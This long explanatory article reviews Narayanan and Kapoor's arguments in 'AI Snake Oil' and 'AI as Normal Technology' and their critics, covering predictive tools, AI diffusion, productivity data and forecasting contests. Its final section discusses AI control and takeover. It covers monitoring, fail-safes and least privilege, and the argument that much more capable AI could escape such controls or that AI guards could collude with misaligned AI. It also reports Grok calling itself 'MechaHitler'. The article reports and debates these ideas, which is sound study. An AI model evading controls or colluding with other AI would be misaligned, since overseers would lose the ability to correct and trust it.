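# From "AI Snake Oil" to "AI as Normal Technology": Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and its critics

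## What did "AI Snake Oil" argue, and what changed in 2025?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who write together about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and how it affects society. Narayanan is a professor at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy; Kapoor began working with him there as a student. They became widely known through their book *AI Snake Oil* (September 2024), which taught readers to recognize AI products that do not work, and their essay "AI as Normal Technology," which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. In the essay, they argue that even very capable AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They argue against the view that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly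 everything, is coming soon and may escape human control. Ezra Klein called the essay "extremely influential" when he introduced Narayanan in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

The two titles refer to different kinds of AI, which explains much of the apparent reversal from AI as a fraud to AI as the next electricity.

### From a talk to a book

The phrase "AI snake oil" comes from a talk that Narayanan gave at MIT in November 2019 and repeated for a general audience in January 2021 (Hulette, 2021, *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil*). The annotated slides of the talk, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, begin with software that scored job applicants from a 30-second video by analyzing body language and speech patterns, ignoring what the applicant said. Narayanan called it "essentially an elaborate random number generator." He attributed such products to the breadth of the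 term "AI." Some of the technologies it covers had made real progress, and companies were using the label to sell unrelated things.

Narayanan sorted AI applications by how accurate they could become. Perception tasks, such as recognizing faces or reading medical scans, have a right answer, so software improves quickly with more data and computing power. Spam filtering and hate speech detection involve judgments that reasonable people disagree about, so some error will always remain. He called predicting social outcomes, such as who will commit another crime or do well in a job, "fundamentally dubious."

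Narayanan's main evidence was the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition with 457 researchers. The organizers supplied about 13,000 pieces of information on each family and asked for predictions of how the children and their households would fare. They scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. Narayanan reported that most people expect values between 0.5 and 0.8. The best entries scored far lower and hardly beat a simple linear formula with four variables. He found the same pattern in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It used 137 features and was right about 65% of the time, while a formula with only age and number of prior offenses was right 67% of the time.

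Narayanan objected that "AI" prediction tools demanded more personal data and were harder to explain than simple formulas, without being substantially more accurate. He did not claim that prediction is useless, and he conceded in his notes that simple formulas often beat experienced professionals, because human judgments are inconsistent.

The slides went viral. Kapoor was then taking a course on the limits of prediction that Narayanan co-taught, according to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*, and the two decided to write a book. Their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, had more than 60,000 readers by October 2025. The book's central distinction is between predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to a person so that someone can base a decision on the forecast, and generative AI, such as chatbots, which produces text, images or code. An interviewer for Princeton Engineering recalled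 that the book compares using the word "AI" for both to using "vehicle" for every means of transport.

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor applied the term "snake oil" mostly to predictive AI, which they said "will likely never work." They were far more favorable about generative AI. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for Jotwell in June 2026, called the book "two books in one" and thought the title fitted only half of it. Collins (2026) read it the same way in *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*.

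### Why predictive tools fail

The book's harshest chapters are based on research in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines predictive optimization as using machine learning (software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote) to predict a future outcome, then using that prediction to make a decision about an individual. A college does this if it uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predicted grades. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't meet the definition, and neither does training a model to imitate the college's admissions officers.

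The team, which included Narayanan, read 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 applications that met its criteria. It chose eight consequential ones and checked whether seven objections applied to each. The cases below are the team's own examples, and some are not among the eight.

| Objection | Case |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Courts set higher bail for defendants with high risk scores, and higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely |
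| The software predicts the wrong thing | Optum's ImpactPro looked for patients with great medical needs by predicting their costs, which also depend on access to care |
| The training data do not match the place of use | Some courts use a risk tool where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and so detain too many people |
| Social outcomes resist prediction | Epic's sepsis tool performed much worse in hospitals than its maker had claimed |
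| Technical fixes do not remove unequal treatment | Oregon withdrew a tool for choosing which families to investigate, after critics found racial bias in a similar one |
| People cannot effectively contest the result | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and the cabinet later resigned |
| People adapt to the formula | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favored patients whose kidneys failed young |

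Wang and colleagues found that every objection applied to all eight applications, though the evidence for some pairings was only partial or circumstantial. They concluded that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise. To help people demand this, they drew up 27 questions, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*.

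The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had made a serious opposing argument, that many policy problems need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has to know whether it will rain, and carrying one does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues replied that they had found no real decision about people that works like this. Detaining a defendant or investigating a family changes what happens next, so an accurate forecast does not tell the official which action is best. That reply seems right for bail, and it means that some of their objections would still apply even if the forecasts became very good.

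### The sepsis tool

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, built a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff. The company claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so random scoring would have an AUC of 0.5.

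*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the tool on 27,697 patients and measured 0.63. According to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis, and the tool missed 1,709 of them (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of patients. It therefore caught 843 cases with nearly 7,000 alerts, or roughly one true case for every eight alerts.

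Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which doctors do not find meaningful. Another part came from the model's inputs, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records that is a strong sign of sepsis, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat it, but an alert that comes after the prescription is too late to help.

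Both mistakes can be fixed, so the case is an awkward example of the claim that "social outcomes resist prediction." Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems and measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. The new version outperformed the old one at every site but still raised many false alarms. At a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. More than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

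### The 2025 thesis and the word "normal"

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that today's AI is a tool, and that thinking of it as a humanlike mind does not help explain its effects. The prediction is that large economic and social effects will take decades, because it takes time to invent a method, build products on it and get society to use them. The prescription is that governments and companies should treat AI as something people can and should control, without relying on drastic intervention or a technical breakthrough. They call this their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it.

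The word "normal" has caused Narayanan and Kapoor trouble ever since. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and do not use the word to mean weak or mundane. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that AI is not "like a hammer or a toothbrush," put it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and added, "We're not AI skeptics."

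"Normal" does not mean predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) noted that AI companions and "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers, while the widely expected wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived. They consider this unpredictability typical of powerful technologies, whose effects depend on what people do with them. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a plainer title, but they kept "normal" to distance themselves from people who treat AI as a new species.

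### How far was this a change of mind?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their subject changed. In September 2025 they wrote that the essay's reception had surprised them, and that they would spend more of their time on the medium-term future and less on present products. They renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology and announced a book, to be finished in late 2026 and published in 2027. On the page introducing the earlier book, they wrote that the new project "picks up where AI Snake Oil left off." In July 2026 Narayanan said they were still turning the essay into a book. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a non-profit research organization, STABL, to study how society adapts to advanced AI.

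The harms Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize changed too. In the talk and the 2023 paper, the typical victim is someone kept in jail or out of a job by a bad forecast. In the essay, they worry more about people and organizations advancing their own interests with AI that works. Their list of systemic risks includes entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, inequality, concentration of power, loss of social trust, a polluted information environment, a weaker free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. They doubt that any of these would end humanity, but they think that if AI is a normal technology, these risks are far more important than the catastrophes that dominate debates about superintelligence.

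This was a change of emphasis, since Narayanan had already raised the worry in 2019. He put an asterisk beside face recognition then to mark "ethical concerns because of high accuracy," and predicted that it would keep getting better, adding "that's exactly why we should worry." The book also covers AI that does harm even when it works well, such as face recognition used for mass surveillance. Narayanan later told MIT Sloan that such surveillance is harmful partly because it now works so well.

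Narayanan and Kapoor also reused other material from their earlier work in the essay. The "ladder of generality," which depicts computing history as a series of steps that each let programmers do more tasks with less effort, comes from the book. Ohm found early versions of the essay's main arguments in the book's chapter on existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also continued to work on predictive tools, co-writing a working paper on predictive decision systems with Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025).

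The essay also uses the sepsis tool, which in 2023 illustrated the limits of prediction, to help explain why hospitals, courts and insurers adopt new AI methods slowly. It argues that complex models fail in ways testers do not foresee, so institutions stay with old and simple statistics. The case does not support this very well. According to Wong and colleagues, the first version of Epic's tool was a penalized logistic regression, which is just the kind of old statistical method the essay describes. It was already running in hundreds of hospitals when outside researchers showed how poorly it worked, so the case mainly shows that hospitals can adopt a bad tool quickly. The essay offers better evidence when it observes, more broadly, that most of the "about 50" applications in the 2023 paper rely on decades-old techniques.

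Narayanan and Kapoor's tone on regulation changed markedly. In 2023 they wanted developers of an entire class of software to justify themselves before going ahead. In 2025 they warned that labeling whole fields such as hiring or insurance "high-risk" "may be a category error," and worried about governments too cautious to use AI at all. The positions are compatible, because "AI as Normal Technology" still treats automated decisions about people as highly consequential, but it gives much more space to the downsides of restricting or forgoing AI. Ohm saw a similar change in their treatment of power. He thought the book's "storm-the-barricades fervor" about who controls AI had faded into milder proposals, such as research funding and early warning systems. That is slightly unfair, since the essay also proposes taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, though its main recommendations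 are the milder ones.

### Watters's objection

Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology, made a more hostile version of this complaint in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on November 23, 2026 (Watters, 2026). She asked what had happened between "snake oil" and "normal." In her view, AI had not begun to work as advertised, and she suggested that perhaps people had grown used to the industry's deceptions. She allowed that her reading might be ungenerous and that Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing against predictions of doom. Her deeper objection was to the story she hears in the word "normal," in which AI is the latest in a line of "mainstream and mundane technologies," each carrying society toward progress. Drawing on the historian David Noble, she argued that this story hides the companies and government agencies whose interests steer research, and makes their choices look inevitable.

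Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered some of this. They had explicitly rejected "mundane", and they had applied the "snake oil" label mostly to predictive AI, whereas "AI as Normal Technology" is mainly about general-purpose systems and their successors. They also reject technological determinism, the idea that technology itself determines what happens to society. Two weeks before Watters spoke, Kapoor and colleagues had criticized AI executives for that belief.

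In the same post, however, they criticized people who treat existing institutions and professions as fixed and expect AI to adapt to them. They wrote that preserving the status quo for its own sake stands in the way of progress, and gave resistance to self-driving cars as an example. On this point they do disagree with Watters. She wants to keep open the option of refusing the technology, and to ask who benefits before calling its spread progress. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to decide how AI spreads, and mostly take for granted that it should.

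## Why would capable AI change the economy slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly even if models improve quickly. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they divide the path from a new method to its widespread use into three stages. Each stage has its own "speed limits," which are obstacles outside the model that delay the effects of a new capability.

Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society, which begins with individual decisions to adopt them and can require changes to companies, social norms and laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan gives an example of each. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the innovation,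 and people who make their own simple apps with it are an early case of diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the least weight on limits to invention. They mention the cost of computing power and AI researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But they think their argument would hold however quickly methods improved, even if AI did the AI research, because benefits and harms come mainly from using AI.

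### From a model to a product

An AI system may be able to do a task but not reliably, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the "capability-reliability gap." An agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten would be impressive in a demonstration, but it would make too many mistakes to be a good travel agent.

Closing the gap usually takes practice in the real world, which is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learn from repeated practice. Better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions, and the data from those drives improve the software. But the process took over two decades, because developers could not expand the driving much at each step without endangering people.

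Change can be slow even where nobody's safety is at risk, because much of what an organization knows is not written down and a model cannot learn it from documents. Developers may have to repeat the cycle of trial and correction in each industry, and sometimes in each company. Privacy rules and commercial caution also limit how much data companies share. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies have good reasons to restrict.

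Regulation slows adoption further. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to extend such limits as new dangerous uses appear. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden market plunge that automated trading probably helped cause and that led to new curbs on trading. Their forecast of slow diffusion in these fields therefore depends partly on politics, since a government could loosen the rules.

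### Why exam scores mislead

AI developers measure progress mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are useful for comparing methods but are poor measures of how useful a model is at work. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to practice. The exam mainly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and tests much less of what lawyers do for clients. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

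AI's usefulness is hardest to test in the most important work. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because it has clear right answers. Preparing a legal filing is harder to test because it involves strategy, on which good lawyers disagree, but automating it would change the profession far more. Forecasts can also rely on what is easy to test. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in math, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think reaching it would reveal little about AI's effects. They would rather give a product to professionals and measure how much it helps. In April 2025 they judged that such studies usually found modest gains.

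A large US survey supports their distinction between what AI could do and what people use it for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared actual use with "exposure scores," which estimate how much AI could affect each occupation. The best scores explained about half of the variation in use between occupations. One score predicted that 54% of receptionists would use AI, but only 7.6% did. It predicted 19.5% for construction equipment operators, but 60.7% used it. The economists suggest that compliance rules, confidential data and rigid workflows limit clerical workers' use of AI, while people with more freedom at work find uses that the scores miss.

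### Electrification and the redesign of work

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economist Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Factory owners who switched gained little at first. A steam engine had driven a whole factory through shafts and belts, so machines stood where the shafts could reach them. Large gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. Owners also had to give workers more autonomy and change hiring and training. Industries could learn what worked only by experimenting.

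The example shows that a technology can be widespread and valuable for a long time without raising productivity much. It is weaker evidence that AI will take 40 years, because factory owners had to replace buildings and machinery, while office workers can open a chatbot on a computer they already have. The factories' reorganization is more relevant to AI. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI often speeds up steps that are not bottlenecks. They compared this to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In law, they expect competition to absorb much of the gain, presumably because each side can use the time it saves to produce more material that the other must answer.

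Narayanan and Kapoor also give an economic reason to doubt sudden change. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. Because the set of valuable tasks keeps changing, they do not expect AI to automate most of the economy all at once.

### How much work does AI assist?

Narayanan and Kapoor took their adoption figures from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64. The economists found that 39.4% used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it lightly, and the economists estimated that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. They assumed that AI makes people 25% more productive while they use it, the median result of five randomized trials. Multiplying the share of hours by 25% gives the essay's estimate of a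 0.125 to 0.875 percentage point gain in labor productivity. The economists warned that results from small trials might not hold across the economy.

After changing the order of their questions, Bick and colleagues raised these 2024 estimates to 45% of adults and 1% to 7% of work hours, which doubles the implied gain. Use has also grown since then.

| Measure (US, ages 18 to 64) | 2024 | Mid-2026 |
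|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved by it | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The first two rows come from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), and the next two from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The last row comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), in which Bick, Blandin and Deming asked workers how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI.

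These answers can be used to check the assumed 25%, which means saving 15 minutes of extra work for every hour of AI use. In mid-2026, workers used AI for 6.3% of their hours and saved 2.17% of their hours, so the time saved was about 34% of the time spent using AI, or 21 minutes per hour. The figure for late 2024 was also about 34%. By this measure, AI saved no more time per hour of use in mid-2026 than in late 2024, even though the models had become much better. Total savings grew because people used AI for more of their work.

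That would be striking support for Narayanan and Kapoor, but the measurements are rough. The assisted hours are the midpoint between a low and a high estimate, as Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. The savings are workers' own guesses, and the highest answer they can choose is "more than 4 additional hours" a week. Someone who saves 20 hours gives the same answer as someone who saves five, so the survey could miss large gains among the heaviest users.

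### The boldest adopters

Those users are central to the main reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses humans within a few years. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users of AI, but that the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital that buys a prediction tool needs meetings, a contract, technical staff and training, while a doctor who wants a second opinion can just ask ChatGPT.

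The group cites one survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also disputes that hours of use measure a technology's importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. The adopters that matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It concedes that factories will adopt AI more slowly.

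Other data support the figure for lawyers better than the one for doctors. Bick and colleagues found that 50.1% of workers who research laws and precedents use AI for it, far more than the exposure scores predicted. But only 4.2% of workers who evaluate patients or clients and 4.9% of those who prescribe treatments use AI for those tasks. These figures cover nurses and other staff as well as doctors, and count only regular use, so they do not directly contradict the 76%. In a more closely comparable survey by the American Medical Association, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Many doctors have probably tried AI on a clinical question, but far fewer rely on it routinely.

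The group is right that individuals often adopt AI before their employers do. Allen (2026) reported in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Still, employers matter a great deal. In the 2024 survey, Bick and colleagues found that 82.9% of workers whose employers encouraged AI use had adopted it, against 7.1% of those who reported no encouragement. Some of that gap must reflect the kinds of jobs in which employers encourage AI use, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers simply bypass institutions.

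The boldest adopters matter more for some questions than for others. National productivity depends on everyone's work, so a few enthusiastic companies cannot raise it much unless others copy them or buy what they make. But a small number of AI developers or military units could matter enormously for safety, even if everyone else adopts AI slowly. The reply is therefore much stronger as an argument about power and risk than about the speed of economic growth.

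### Can AI learn faster from experience?

The AI Futures Project also rejects the lesson that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so nothing about driving requires two decades. The group thinks AI learned slowly because it had poor data efficiency, meaning that it learned little from a given amount of experience. The group expects data efficiency to improve along with other abilities, possibly beyond the human level. It applies the same reasoning to knowledge of society, and notes that ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day that a more data-efficient AI could learn something useful from.

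This is a good objection to treating 20 years as a fixed limit. Better data efficiency would shorten the learning, but much of the testing needed to prove safety would remain. A teenager learning to drive already has more than 15 years of experience of the physical world, and society tolerates new drivers' crashes. A company that wants to put the same software in thousands of cars has to show that it rarely fails, and finding rare failures takes a lot of driving. Likewise, an AI system might correctly predict from little data that a drug is safe over five years, but regulators would still have reason to wait for patients to take it for five years.

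### "Deployment is not diffusion"

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the group point by point, but they addressed the speed of diffusion. Their main reply was that having access to a capability is different from using it. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismissed a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, because that is too little time for people to change how they work.

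Thinking models are a weaker example than they seem, because the guide also credits GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to use such a model, with a dramatic increase in their use. One product change removed much of an obstacle that had looked like slow human habit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it feels much faster than it is because people now have to decide about each new tool as soon as they hear of it.

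The 2026 surveys mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI adoption is shallow. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth column calls it "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have a majority of workers using it. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in August 2026. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* finds that AI rarely does most or all of a task. When it does, workers report saving time in 53% of cases, compared with 37% when it does only part. They used 66% of its outputs unchanged or with minor edits, so the reliability gap is already fairly small for many everyday tasks.

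Use may also deepen as people gain experience. Bick and colleagues found that differences between people explain far more about who uses AI for a task than differences between tasks do. People who had used AI for at least six months applied it to about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, who did about five tasks on average. This is the slow learning Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it means today's light use is weak evidence of where adoption will stop.

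### Productivity, jobs and revenue

US productivity, or output per hour worked, rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but at only 0.3% in manufacturing (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic (Marketplace, *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy*, 2026), so a good quarter is not in itself evidence of AI's effect.

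The survey of hours saved gives a rough idea of AI's share. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Bick and colleagues estimated that saving 1.4% of work hours would raise productivity by 1.1%. At the same ratio, the 2.17% of hours saved in mid-2026 would raise it by about 1.7%, roughly twice the top of the essay's range. But that is the total gain since generative AI appeared. Savings were already 1.81% a year earlier, so the increase would add only about 0.3 percentage points to that year's growth. Even this assumes that workers use the saved time to do more work, and the economists point out that some may quietly take it as leisure.

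There is little sign yet that AI is affecting jobs broadly. Most companies surveyed in the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* expected AI to change their staffing little or not at all over the next year, though many expected to need different skills. This fits the view that AI will change the economy slowly, but it is weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because the decisive changes in that scenario begin inside AI companies.

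The AI Futures Project suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people is what they will pay for it, and that this is growing at a historic rate. Revenue shows that customers expect AI to be valuable, and it captures the heavy users that surveys of hours can miss, but it does not show that those customers have become more productive. Factory owners bought electric motors for decades before productivity gains appeared, so fast-growing sales are compatible with either view.

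Hours of use are the best direct measure of AI's diffusion. The share of US work hours in which people use AI rose by about half in under two years, from 4.1% to 6.3%. If it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half of all work hours in around 2060, which is about as slow as electricity's effect on factories. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, it will reach half in the mid-2030s, which is too late to fit the *AI 2027* scenario but much faster than electrification. Two years of data are too few to tell which path it is on.

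## Can people keep control of very capable AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they still think people can stay in charge. Their argument distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how far it can change the world around it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they break the feared loss of control into two steps. Growing capabilities first give AI systems more power, which then lets them escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making an AI system's behavior follow the intentions of its developers and users. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step by limiting the power that people give to AI, however capable it becomes.

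Narayanan and Kapoor support this by arguing that people today have almost the same biology as their prehistoric ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. They count AI among those tools, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI."

The AI Futures Project answers with a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. The joke uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet obviously is. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, objects more directly that any improvement in AI also improves "people with AI," so the comparison holds by definition. In chess, teams of a human and a computer were once thought to beat computers alone, but by about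 2013 the human contributed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as an exception that depends on speed. According to the critique, however, AI also far outperforms people at predicting the shapes of proteins, a task that doesn't depend on speed.

The comparison is also weak because it assumes the AI is working for the people, which is the point in dispute. The case for control depends instead on companies and governments withholding power from systems that could use it badly.

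### Will anyone withhold power?

Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will mostly keep control of very capable AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. For example, the cautious Waymo leads the self-driving car industry, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media companies had less reason to be careful. People blame the manufacturer when a car crashes, but it is very hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone, which also made regulators slow to act.

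They also expect organizations to test AI on minor tasks before giving it major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible stole them, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are this careful. It points to an untested update in 2025 that led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler." The company took Grok offline only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This is good evidence that a developer can be careless and keep its users, but weaker evidence about control, since Grok could do little besides talk.

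Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. The AI Futures Project thinks this omits the main cause of arms races. The US military buys its most advanced AI from civilian companies (it signed $800 million in contracts with four of them in mid-2025), so a government that wants military strength has a reason not to restrain those companies. The omission is serious for an argument about power, because armed forces may have stronger reasons than any business to let AI act quickly and with little supervision, and they don't lose customers when they make mistakes.

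### Ordinary controls and their limits

Most of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from older branches of engineering. Auditors check a system before release and periodically afterwards, and monitoring alerts people when it behaves unexpectedly. Fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state. The principle of "least privilege," from computer security, gives each program access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make an AI's actions reversible, or have simpler and more reliable AI systems watch more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because either that person would approve decisions without scrutiny or the company would lose business to a competitor that skipped the check. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

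The AI Futures Project supports such controls for AI that is close to human level. In its scenario, a mediocre control system gives humanity extra time, which helps it survive. The group expects the controls to fail against much more capable AI. To explain why, it cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will stop any attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, which nothing will stop. Organizations that face foreign spies therefore worry about their staff's loyalty, which is the human version of alignment. The group also doubts that AI can guard against AI if every available system is misaligned, because the guard and the attacker could make a deal.

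Both sides think control depends partly on how capable AI becomes. The AI Futures Project grants that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and did not pursue goals of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control is much easier if AI never becomes meaningfully more capable than people using AI, and especially if it can't persuade people better than any human could. They made two predictions relevant to this.

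### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people already perform nearly as well as possible in many areas, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

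The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to forecasting skill to lie at the human level. Someone who assumed in 1980 that people had already reached the limit would have placed it at the skill of professional pundits, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better. In a footnote, though, the group concedes that the limit could be exactly at the current human level.

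*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a recurring contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting bots. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Round | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
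| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Professionals still took the top four individual places, ahead of every bot, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

Bots did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that a bot was leading the summer tournament on August 20, with two more in the top five. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind.

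The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a standard set of questions. The result came about a year before the institute's projected date of mid-2027, which *AI is Not Normal Technology* had cited. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses superforecasters' predictions from 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus contests, where people and bots answered the same questions at the same time.

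The forecasting prediction has narrowly survived. AI has caught up with teams of professionals but hasn't clearly passed them, and the questions cover more than geopolitics. The critique called the prediction nearly falsified too early. A tie is also what we would expect if people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. The next few rounds will be more informative than the last two, because bots that keep improving should soon pull ahead unless there is a ceiling. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) thinks AI already equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, citing the Metaculus Cup. He considers it an open question whether AI can do as well on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

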